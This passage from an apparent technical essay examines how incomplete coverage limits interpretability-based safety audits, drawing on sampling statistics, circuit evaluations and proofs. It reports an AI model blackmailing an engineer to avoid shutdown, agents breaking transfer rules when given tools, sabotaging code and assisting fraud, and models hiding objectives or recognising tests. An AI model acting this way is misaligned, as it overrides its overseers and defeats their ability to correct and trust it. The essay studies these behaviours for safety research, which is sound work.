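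| | Pooled sample | 300 per domain |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in the smallest domain | about 3 | 300 |
| Upper limit on its failure rate | 63% | 1% |
| Upper limit on the overall failure rate | 0.1% | 0.9% |

(The 63% comes from the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/3), since the rule of three is a poor approximation for so few tests.)

Stratified sampling makes the claim about the smallest domain about sixty times stronger but the claim about the whole nine times weaker, which is usually worthwhile in a safety audit. The auditor still needs a pooled sample to estimate the missing mass, because stratifying covers only the domains already on the list. Grouping inputs by attribution may suggest a few more domains to add.

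### Behaviours seen only a few times

A behaviour that turned up twice isn't missing, but the auditor has hardly tested it. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, extend the idea to such cases. They divide the situations in which a machine learning system will operate into states, and define the *blind-spot mass* as

B(τ) = Σ P(x), summed over all states x that occur fewer than τ times in the data

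where P(x) is the probability of the state in deployment. With τ = 1, this is the missing mass. The system's overall accuracy is then

(1 − B) × accuracy on well-supported states + B × accuracy on the rest

This shows how much weight the thinly covered states carry, but it doesn't show that the system does badly on them.

Pal and colleagues computed B(5) for recordings from wearable motion sensors and for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code. It was about 95% for both, and they take the match as evidence that poor coverage is a general property of deployed systems.

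The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because B depends on how finely the researchers divide the data into states. The sensor dataset has 1,674 recordings of 12 activities. If each activity is one state, B(5) can't be more than 2.6%, since at most 11 activities could have as few as four recordings each. The 95% figure appeared only after Pal and colleagues also divided the recordings finely by the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement.

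These results also don't use the Good–Turing estimate, although the paper's subtitle mentions a Good–Turing framework. Pal and colleagues used each state's share of the sample as its probability, which gives every unseen state a probability of zero, so B(1) is always zero.

The threshold is useful for an auditor, but five is far too low. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, five clean tests of a behaviour are consistent with a failure rate of up to 45%. Lowering that limit to 5% takes about 60 clean tests.

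### When the estimates fail

All of these calculations assume that the inputs are independent draws. A similar assumption failed when Chang and colleagues estimated how often a person's tweets would contain new words. They split one author's tweets at random, made the estimate from one half and checked it on the other, which contained more new words than the interval allowed. They suggest that some topics come up in a single tweet and never again. If a word occurs three times in that tweet, it doesn't count as a singleton, so the estimate doesn't account for how easily such words turn up. An auditor who takes many contexts from each document will have the same problem, and can avoid it by taking one context per document.

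The calculations also assume that future inputs come from the same distribution as the sample. An auditor can learn little about a coding assistant from an estimate made on web text, and none of the guarantees hold when an attacker chooses the inputs.

The assumption most likely to fail in interpretability is that the auditor can tell the classes apart. The classes come from the auditor's understanding of the head, which is what the audit is supposed to check. Treating every context as its own behaviour would give 2,000 singletons and an estimated missing mass of 100%, while filing everything under "copying" would give no singletons and an estimate of zero. Realistic mistakes fall between these extremes. For example, an auditor could easily file head 10.2's work on digits and on web links under "copies an earlier token", and then nothing in the sample would look new.

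Even when the estimated missing mass is correct and very small, the sample can lack the case that matters. For example, a phrase that changes what the head does might occur in one context in a million. If the sample lacks that phrase, it adds only 0.0001 percentage points to the missing mass, too little to notice, but it would occur about a thousand times in a billion contexts. Pal and colleagues propose multiplying each state's probability by a risk weight, so that in their example a fall counts five times as much as walking. This helps with rare states already on the list, but not with behaviours nobody has seen, because nobody can assign them a weight.

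### Looking for the worst inputs

An auditor worried about rare failures can search for them, as *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) does for three published circuits. Two are in GPT-2 Small, one for the names task and one that completes ranges of years with a later year. The third is in a small attention-only model and predicts the next parameter in a Python function's documentation.

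For each task they drew 1,000 prompts and 1,000 *corrupted* prompts, which follow the same template with different contents. They ran the circuit on all one million pairs of a prompt and a corrupted prompt, setting the activations outside the circuit to those from the corrupted prompt. For each pair they measured the KL divergence between the full model's prediction and the circuit's.

| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Worst pair |
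|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Python parameters | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Years | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

Even on its ten worst pairs, the years circuit gave the same top answer as the model. The names circuit did worse. On its worst input, in which Tiffany and Sean go to the house and Sean gives a basketball to someone, the model answers "Tiffany" and the circuit answers "them".

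The failures' common features are harder to identify. The researchers noticed that many of the worst prompts for the names task involve a kiss or a necklace, and they suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. They report further evidence for this, but the ten worst pairs don't strongly support it, because they contain only six different sentences, three of which are about a basketball. In all ten pairs, however, the right answer is a woman's name and every name in the corrupted prompt is a man's. An auditor would have to test both patterns on new prompts.

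For the Python task, seven of the ten worst pairs share one corrupted prompt, which has a parameter called "file". The circuit answered "file" in all seven, although the real prompts don't contain it.

This test is harsher than earlier evaluations, which used corrupted prompts that stayed closer to the original, for instance by keeping the same place and object. Returning to those closer prompts improved the average fit, but the worst pair of names was still about 15 standard deviations from the mean.

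The search was also limited because it drew prompts at random from templates and kept the worst results. In the names template, the object being given is one of only eight. With random draws, the worst of 59 independent results is at or above the true 95th percentile with 95% confidence, which is another form of the rule of three. The million pairs reuse the same prompts, so uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso treat them as only 1,000 independent draws. But without further assumptions, no number of draws can limit how bad the result on the worst input could be.

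An auditor can search beyond a template by rewording real sentences. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) replaced words with synonyms and compared the 20 most active latents before and after. With one SAE family for GPT-2, changing a single word left an average overlap of 0.37, or about 11 shared latents out of 20. For Gemma 2 2B, the overlap was 0.78, or 17 to 18 shared latents. In one example, the top latents for a request about growing a pathogen switched from the biological sense of "culture" to workplace culture, so an auditor who relied on them would have let the request through.

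Some of this instability comes from the model itself. GPT-2's next-token prediction changed for 21% of the single-word replacements, so a change in the latents doesn't necessarily indicate a fault in the SAE.

### Why activating every neuron isn't enough

Software engineers often use *code coverage*, the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests execute, to decide where to look next for faults. A line that no test has run is an obvious place to look.

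Pei, Cao and colleagues brought the idea to neural networks in *DeepXplore* (2017) with *neuron coverage*, the share of neurons that at least one test input activates above a threshold. This measure has turned out to be a poor guide to faults. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada and colleagues generated test inputs designed to raise neuron coverage and found that higher coverage led to tests that found fewer faults, looked less natural and favoured some output classes over others.

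One likely reason is that a neuron counts as covered once it activates, whatever else it does. By that standard, one prompt about digits would cover head 10.2, and the tester would have no reason to try a web link. Code coverage has a similar weakness, since running a line once doesn't show that it works for every value, but a line of code, unlike a neuron, has a stated purpose.

### Proving a bound over every input

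A search can find failures but can't show that none remain. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses explanations of how a model works to prove a lower bound on its accuracy over its whole input space.

The models are tiny transformers with one attention head and no feed-forward block. The input is four whole numbers from 0 to 63, and the model has to output the largest. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million. The explanation is that the head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and copies what it attends to.

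The researchers trained 151 such models and tried 102 ways of proving a lower bound on accuracy. These fall into three groups:

- The brute-force proof runs the model on every input. It gives the exact accuracy but takes far too long for anything larger.
- A shorter proof uses the model's structure. It checks only sequences with at most three different numbers. If the model is right on all of those that can be made from a longer mix, while keeping its largest and last numbers, it must be right on the mix as well.
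- The shortest proofs use the whole explanation. They replace whatever it leaves out with the values that would hurt the model most.

| Proof | Accuracy proved, on average | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ |
| At most three different numbers | 95.3% | 2²⁵ |
| Whole explanation | 70.2% | 2²¹ |
| Whole explanation, looser estimates | 34.9% | 2²¹ |

The third proof needs about 67 million times less arithmetic than the first, and it still covers inputs that nobody has run. The models are 99.92% accurate, but this proof guarantees only 70.2% because it assumes the worst about everything it doesn't track.

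This works like an ablation, except that the unexplained part takes its most damaging values instead of its average, so any gap in the explanation will show up. Gross and colleagues found that, among proofs of the same length, bounds were tighter for models that the explanation fitted more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to grade explanations that researchers have found by other methods.

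The main obstacle is noise, because an explanation usually approximates several parts of a network, each with a small error. In practice these errors mostly don't reinforce one another, but unless a proof shows why, it has to assume that they do. When Gross and colleagues separately approximated three of the matrices that determine where the model attends, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the bound useless. Errors can build up more in deeper networks. The researchers suggest that future work might settle for arguments about typical errors instead of worst-case ones.

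A proof also needs an exact statement of what counts as correct. That is easy to write for the task of finding the largest of four numbers, but nobody has such a statement for honesty.

### Proofs about larger networks

Researchers have since written proofs for other kinds of network, but most of these proofs cover only small neighbourhoods around chosen inputs, or a fixed list of inputs, rather than the whole input space.

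Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, searched small image classifiers for circuits that stay close to the full network under every small change to an image's pixels. Circuits from an ordinary search, which checks only sampled images, met this standard in 9.5% to 46.5% of cases, depending on the dataset. When the search required a proof at each step, all the circuits met it. These circuits were slightly larger, with 19 filters instead of 16 on one dataset of everyday objects, but finding one took about 50 minutes instead of a fraction of a second. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that both this approach and compact proofs are still limited to small models.

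For text, a neighbourhood is harder to interpret. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied two heads in the first layer of GPT-2 Small that attend to an earlier occurrence of a repeated name. They tested whether each head's main target stays the same under any small change to the numbers that represent the tokens. For the smallest size of change they tried, they could certify this on all 60 prompts for one head but on only one prompt for the other.

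That is a real difference in what they could prove about the two heads, but the result doesn't extend to new text. The researchers' calibration shows that even changes two to four times the size of the neighbourhood go only 3–7% of the way to the nearest different token, so the neighbourhood contains no other sentence.

Ladner and Althoff built neighbourhoods that do include real synonyms, and bounded how far an SAE's reconstruction can stray from the model's activations anywhere inside them. In GPT-2 the bound was larger in later layers. Retraining one SAE to reduce the bound cut it by about 90%. Even so, they could guarantee only that two or three of the top 20 latents would stay in the top 20. They also had to build each neighbourhood from activations observed at the layer they were analysing, because current verification tools can't follow a set of inputs through the whole model.

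Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, verified a circuit that chooses between a single and a double closing quotation mark in a model the size of GPT-2 Small. The circuit has three connections and agrees with a short symbolic program on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list. To achieve this, Somani removed the model's normalisation steps, replaced the circuit's attention with a small program and readjusted that program's output, so the proof is about a rebuilt model, as Somani states. On a related bracket task, without this rebuilding, the circuit was exact only when it kept all 144 heads.

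Proving agreement on a finite list of prompts amounts to checking each one. The proof also guarantees that small changes to the final activations won't alter the answer, but it doesn't cover prompts outside the list of 1,280, where Somani has already recorded a counterexample.

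## What incomplete coverage does to a safety audit

An auditor can support some claims about a model without a proof over every input. These include *presence claims*, such as "Head 10.2 copies digits on these prompts." Ablating the head on those prompts can support this claim, and the head's behavior on other text can't make it false. An *absence claim*, such as "No component of this model helps it deceive users," needs evidence about every component in every domain, because a single counterexample in any component, on any input, would refute it.

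Regulators increasingly want evidence that a model lacks certain properties. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and similar documents, and they argue that such rules now call for, among other things, evidence that a model has no hidden objectives.

### From "we found none" to "there is none"

To get from a clean search to an absence claim, an auditor needs four more premises:

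1. The search examined every component, and every group of components that could cause harm together.
2. It ran them on every domain the model will meet in use.
3. The method would have recognised a harmful mechanism wherever one was active.
4. The model works the same way in use as it did during the audit.

If all four conditions hold and the search finds nothing, then what it was looking for isn't there. But an auditor can usually document only the clean result and the list of components examined.

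Because a component can behave differently across input domains, the list of examined components can mislead. One Llama 2 head is mostly dormant on Wikipedia text, so auditors who used only Wikipedia could truthfully list it as examined and report no problems. An explanation of head 10.2 tested only on digits would pass, which would give auditors a positive reason to stop examining that head.

A clean search still counts for something. How much depends on s, the chance that the search would have found a harmful mechanism if there was one. If h is the probability before the search that such a mechanism exists, then the probability after a clean result is

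h(1 − s) / (1 − hs)

The table starts from h = 10%. It assumes that a harmful mechanism sits in one component, is equally likely to be in any component, and is recognisable when active.

| Search | s | Probability after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of components, every domain | 90% | 1.1% |
| 30% of components, every domain | 30% | 7.2% |
| 30% of components, on domains where 40% of harmful mechanisms would be active | 12% | 8.9% |
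| Every component, on domains where none would be active | 0% | 10% |

In the last row, the auditors examined the whole model and learned nothing about the risk.

Nobody knows s for a real audit, but researchers can estimate it roughly by training a hidden objective into a model and asking auditors to find it. Seth and Sankarapu cite one such blind exercise, in which teams with interpretability tools did much better than a team without access to the data. This estimate applies to mechanisms like the planted one, but a mechanism active only in an unusual domain may be much harder to find.

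### Instruments that can only confirm presence

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) gives a general form of the problem, describing any observer by which inputs it can tell apart. An interpretability *probe*, a tool that reads some property off the model's internal state, is one such observer. If the probe's readings differ on two inputs, the model's states must differ too, but when the readings match, the states may still differ in something the probe doesn't measure.

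Suppose the state is a pair of numbers and the probe reads only the first. The states (1, 0) and (1, 5) then give the same reading, although later layers may use the second number. The probe can therefore confirm that the model makes a distinction, but it can rule one out only where it loses none of the information in the state.

This is nearly true by definition, but it has useful consequences. If a search finds nothing, repeating the same probe on the same inputs doesn't prove that nothing is there. A second instrument improves the search only if it distinguishes inputs that the existing instruments treat as the same.

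The theory also suggests that an auditor could rule out a hidden response to a suspected trigger phrase by showing that the phrase leaves no trace in the model's internal state, since a model can't respond differently to inputs it doesn't distinguish. An SAE can't show this by itself, because the trace could be in its error term. The auditor would also have to know which phrase to test.

Mahran's results concern distinctions between inputs, which a model can make without doing anything harmful. They also concern what an audit can establish with certainty. A search that finds nothing can still show that a harmful mechanism is unlikely, if it uses a good probe and covers the right domains.

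### How a partial search becomes an all-clear

Barez and colleagues call incomplete coverage the "partial coverage issue" and suggest that false confidence may be the most insidious risk of using interpretability for safety. In their hypothetical example, a team examines 30% of a model's computations, assuming that share could be measured, and reports "we found no deception circuit", but such a circuit could be in the other 70%.

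The other example is closer to normal practice. After fine-tuning a model for safety, a team picks the 1,000 SAE latents most relevant to malicious properties. It finds none that causes deceptive behaviour and concludes that the model is safer. But the team never looked at latents with harmless descriptions, which can also contribute to deception.

Domain partitioning, where a latent does different things on different kinds of text, makes a safety audit more likely to miss harmful latents. If a latent does something harmless on common text and something harmful on rare text, its description will probably mention only the harmless behavior. A team that selects latents by description would then leave that latent out of the audit.

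More careful work reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Barez and colleagues give the example of small networks trained on group operations, which generalise operations like addition. One team explained how the networks computed these operations, a second argued that the explanation was incomplete and offered another, and a third showed that both were incomplete.

One recommendation is that every result state its coverage, including the share of behaviours, features or computations examined and the limits of the tools. For example, an auditor should write that they found no deception circuit among the components and connections with the top 10% of attribution scores, rather than that no deception circuit exists.

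A safety audit's claim to have examined the top 10% of components by attribution score is incomplete unless it names the inputs used. Attribution scores depend on the prompts, so a component that matters only when the model uses tools could easily fall outside the top 10% on chat prompts. Even a claim to have examined 100% of the components would not show which inputs the audit covered.

### Safe in chat, unsafe with tools

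The best-documented gap of this kind is in the behaviour of whole models. In 2025, Anthropic tested models from several developers in fictional scenarios where each model worked as an *agent*, using tools such as email on its own. In some scenarios, the model could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer. Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, which describes the company's later work on the problem.

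*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, nearly all of the safety training consisted of chats without tools. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that this had been enough for models used mainly in chat but not for agents. They think that in the blackmail scenarios, the model fell back on what it had learned before safety training, including from science fiction about AI.

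The evidence for this explanation is indirect but fairly good. Misbehaviour was more common when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, as one would expect if the safety training was tied to the Claude character. Further training also tended to reduce the misbehaviour, which counts against the theory that Anthropic had accidentally rewarded it.

The attempts to fix the problem are just as relevant to an auditor. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in scenarios similar to the tests. This only reduced its average rate of misbehaviour on three tests from 22% to 15%. When the examples also gave ethical reasons for the good behaviour, the rate fell to about 3%.

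Training on scenarios that resembled three tests reduced misbehaviour on those tests, but not on a separate automated audit that covered other situations. An auditor who had only the three tests would have reported a large improvement. Kutasov and colleagues point out that such training can make misalignment harder to detect without making the model much safer.

A different set of examples, in which the AI advised users facing ethical dilemmas, worked better, even though these were ordinary chats without tools. Training on them reduced misbehaviour on the agentic tests by as much as the best test-like training had, with a small fraction of the data, and the model also did better on the separate audit. So safety training in chat can carry over to agentic tasks, depending on what it teaches.

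This evidence shows that behaviour differs between domains, but it doesn't show that any head or expert works only in agentic tasks. The same components could be active in both settings and produce different behaviour because their inputs differ.

*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) makes a more controlled comparison, testing two models on the same prompts and rules with and without tools. The rules, set in a simulated bank, limited each transfer to $1,000 and banned splitting larger sums. Without tools, Llama 3.1 70B never broke the rules in what it wrote. With tools, it broke them or tried to in 63% of plain requests and 85% of requests that described the transfer as an internal adjustment.

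Mistral 7B was less consistent. With tools, it had no violations on plain requests but 76% on internal adjustments. On emergency requests, its rate was 18% with or without tools. (The paper's abstract reports perfect compliance without tools for both models, but the results don't support that for Mistral.)

Both models are old, and the comparison isn't quite equivalent, because a model without tools can break the rules only by recommending something forbidden. Still, it shows that a clean record in text can be weak evidence of what a model will do with tools.

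"Agentic tasks" is also too broad to treat as one domain. Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in its tests. But *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes other failures in frontier models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. Anthropic acknowledges that its auditing is "not yet sufficient to rule out" catastrophic autonomous action by Claude.

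### Whether an audit needs full coverage

Researchers disagree about whether to explain more of the model or to accept the gaps and rely on other safeguards as well.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, and that researchers misread the classic examples of polysemantic neurons. In one old image model, ordinary design improvements raised the share of easily interpreted neurons in the last layer from almost none to 99–100%. Cammarata presents the thesis as a working hypothesis. If it is right, listing every neuron's jobs could become feasible, which would bring auditors closer to supporting claims of absence.

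In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply by the blogger testingthewaters (2026) points out that these conclusions depend on which text Goodfire tested. The blogger would like to see results on jailbreaks, system prompts, gibberish and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt.

A small increase in average loss can hide a large increase on a few inputs. In one of Goodfire's supporting results, removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a mixture-of-experts model raised the loss by only 2.9%. Suppose the average loss was 2, so the increase was 0.058. If all of it fell on 1% of tokens, the loss on those tokens would rise by 5.8, which would cut the probability of the right token by a factor of about 330. The increase may well be spread more evenly, but we can't tell from the average.

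Other groups have moved away from complete explanations. Anthropic's team used to focus mainly on fully understanding how models work, but now gives more weight to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their outputs may catch fewer problems. Another is that Anthropic has had to investigate real incidents of misbehaviour. Google DeepMind's team made a similar move a year earlier (Nanda, 2025, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*).

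Partial tools can be very useful for showing that something is present in a model. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. During the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used this tool to find cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. They confirmed the findings by other methods, without having to explain the rest of the model.

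An audit's claim that a behaviour is absent depends on whether the model can recognise tests. If it can, tests are a separate input domain, and the model's good behaviour there may not carry over to real use.

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, doubt that complete explanations are possible. They argue that nobody can compress terabytes of weights into something a person could grasp, and that any compression would lose the edge cases, where the risks often are. They prefer to start from patterns across many neurons that correspond to broad properties such as honesty.

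The point about compression is weaker than it looks, because software could check a very long explanation piece by piece, without any one person having to hold all of it in mind. The point about edge cases is stronger, and the low coverage of even well-studied components supports it. But it also applies to the alternative of looking at broad patterns instead of single components, which still requires testing in each domain. Barez and colleagues note that *steering vectors*, directions that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, often work less well on related tasks than on the ones they came from.

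Behavioural tests don't fill the gap either, according to Seth and Sankarapu. They consider such tests adequate for showing that a capability is present or for putting bounds on bias, but a model that hides an objective during testing produces the same record as one without it. Mahran similarly concludes that a safety case based on behaviour alone has to assume that the model isn't hiding what it can do.

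Seth and Sankarapu want evaluators who already have pre-release model access to be able to use probes, activation patching and comparisons from before and after training. They cite probes that caught 95–99% of deceptive responses in realistic scenarios, with false alarms on 1% of honest ones. This is good evidence about those scenarios, but the same probes could miss deception in another domain. Seth and Sankarapu accept that interpretability isn't yet mature enough to support claims that a behavior is absent by itself.

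Nobody in this dispute can currently verify that a large model contains no harmful mechanisms. Barez and colleagues would generally let developers deploy models that meet well-defined partial standards, with exceptions for high-stakes uses. That seems reasonable for ordinary services. Where the stakes are high, the auditor should report that the claim of absence is unsupported, so that people deciding whether to deploy the model know they are relying on other safeguards.

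### A coverage statement for one head

A coverage statement makes these limits visible. Suppose an auditor is studying an attention head in a coding assistant. The proposed explanation is that when the model completes a name, the head attends to an earlier use of that name and raises the logit of the token that came next. All the numbers below are invented.

The distribution is 5 million tokens from the assistant's June logs, one from each conversation. "Effect" means the head's direct effect, measured by KL divergence as for L10H7. The auditor wrote the explanation from examples of Python and English chat, then tested it on new examples from four domains.

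| Domain | Share of tokens | Mean effect | Share of total effect | Effect explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 40% | 0.050 | 66.7% | 90% |
| English chat | 45% | 0.010 | 15.0% | 80% |
| Tool calls | 5% | 0.060 | 10.0% | 35% |
| Hindi chat | 2% | 0.050 | 3.3% | 60% |
| Everything else | 8% | 0.019 | 5.0% | not tested |

Weighting the last column by share of total effect gives coverage of 77.5% if the explanation fails on everything in the untested row, and 82.5% if it is right about all of it. The statement should give both figures.

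The 35% for tool calls could mean that the head does something else there, or that its work there is hard to explain. To find out, the auditor wrote a second explanation from examples of tool calls and tested each explanation in both domains.

| Explanation written from | Effect explained on Python | Effect explained on tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Python and English chat | 90% | 35% |
| Tool calls | 20% | 75% |

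The gaps within each column are far larger than the sampling margin of 5 percentage points, so the head probably performs a second function. Using the second explanation for tool calls would raise the lower coverage figure to 81.5%.

To estimate the missing mass, which is the share of the head's effect that comes from behaviours not in the sample, the auditor sampled 10,000 contexts in proportion to the head's effect and sorted them by what the head did. Forty behaviours occurred once and 15 occurred twice. The estimated missing mass is 0.4%, with an approximate interval of 0.24% to 0.56% and a guaranteed upper limit of about 5.5%. All three figures depend on the auditor having sorted the behaviours correctly.

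The statement can then say that copying names accounts for about 90% of the head's direct effect on Python in the June logs. It should also list the claims that the evidence doesn't support:

- "This head only copies names." The results on tool calls count against this.
- "This head plays no part in harmful tool calls." A quarter of its effect on tool calls is still unexplained, even with the second explanation.
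- "The explanation holds in other languages." The auditor tested only English and Hindi, and it did noticeably worse in Hindi.
- "Removing this head would be harmless outside these domains." The measurements leave out its effects through later components and any work that backup heads could take over.
- "The explanation holds against attackers, or after the next round of training." The June logs represent neither.
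- "No component of the model does anything harmful." The auditor examined one head.
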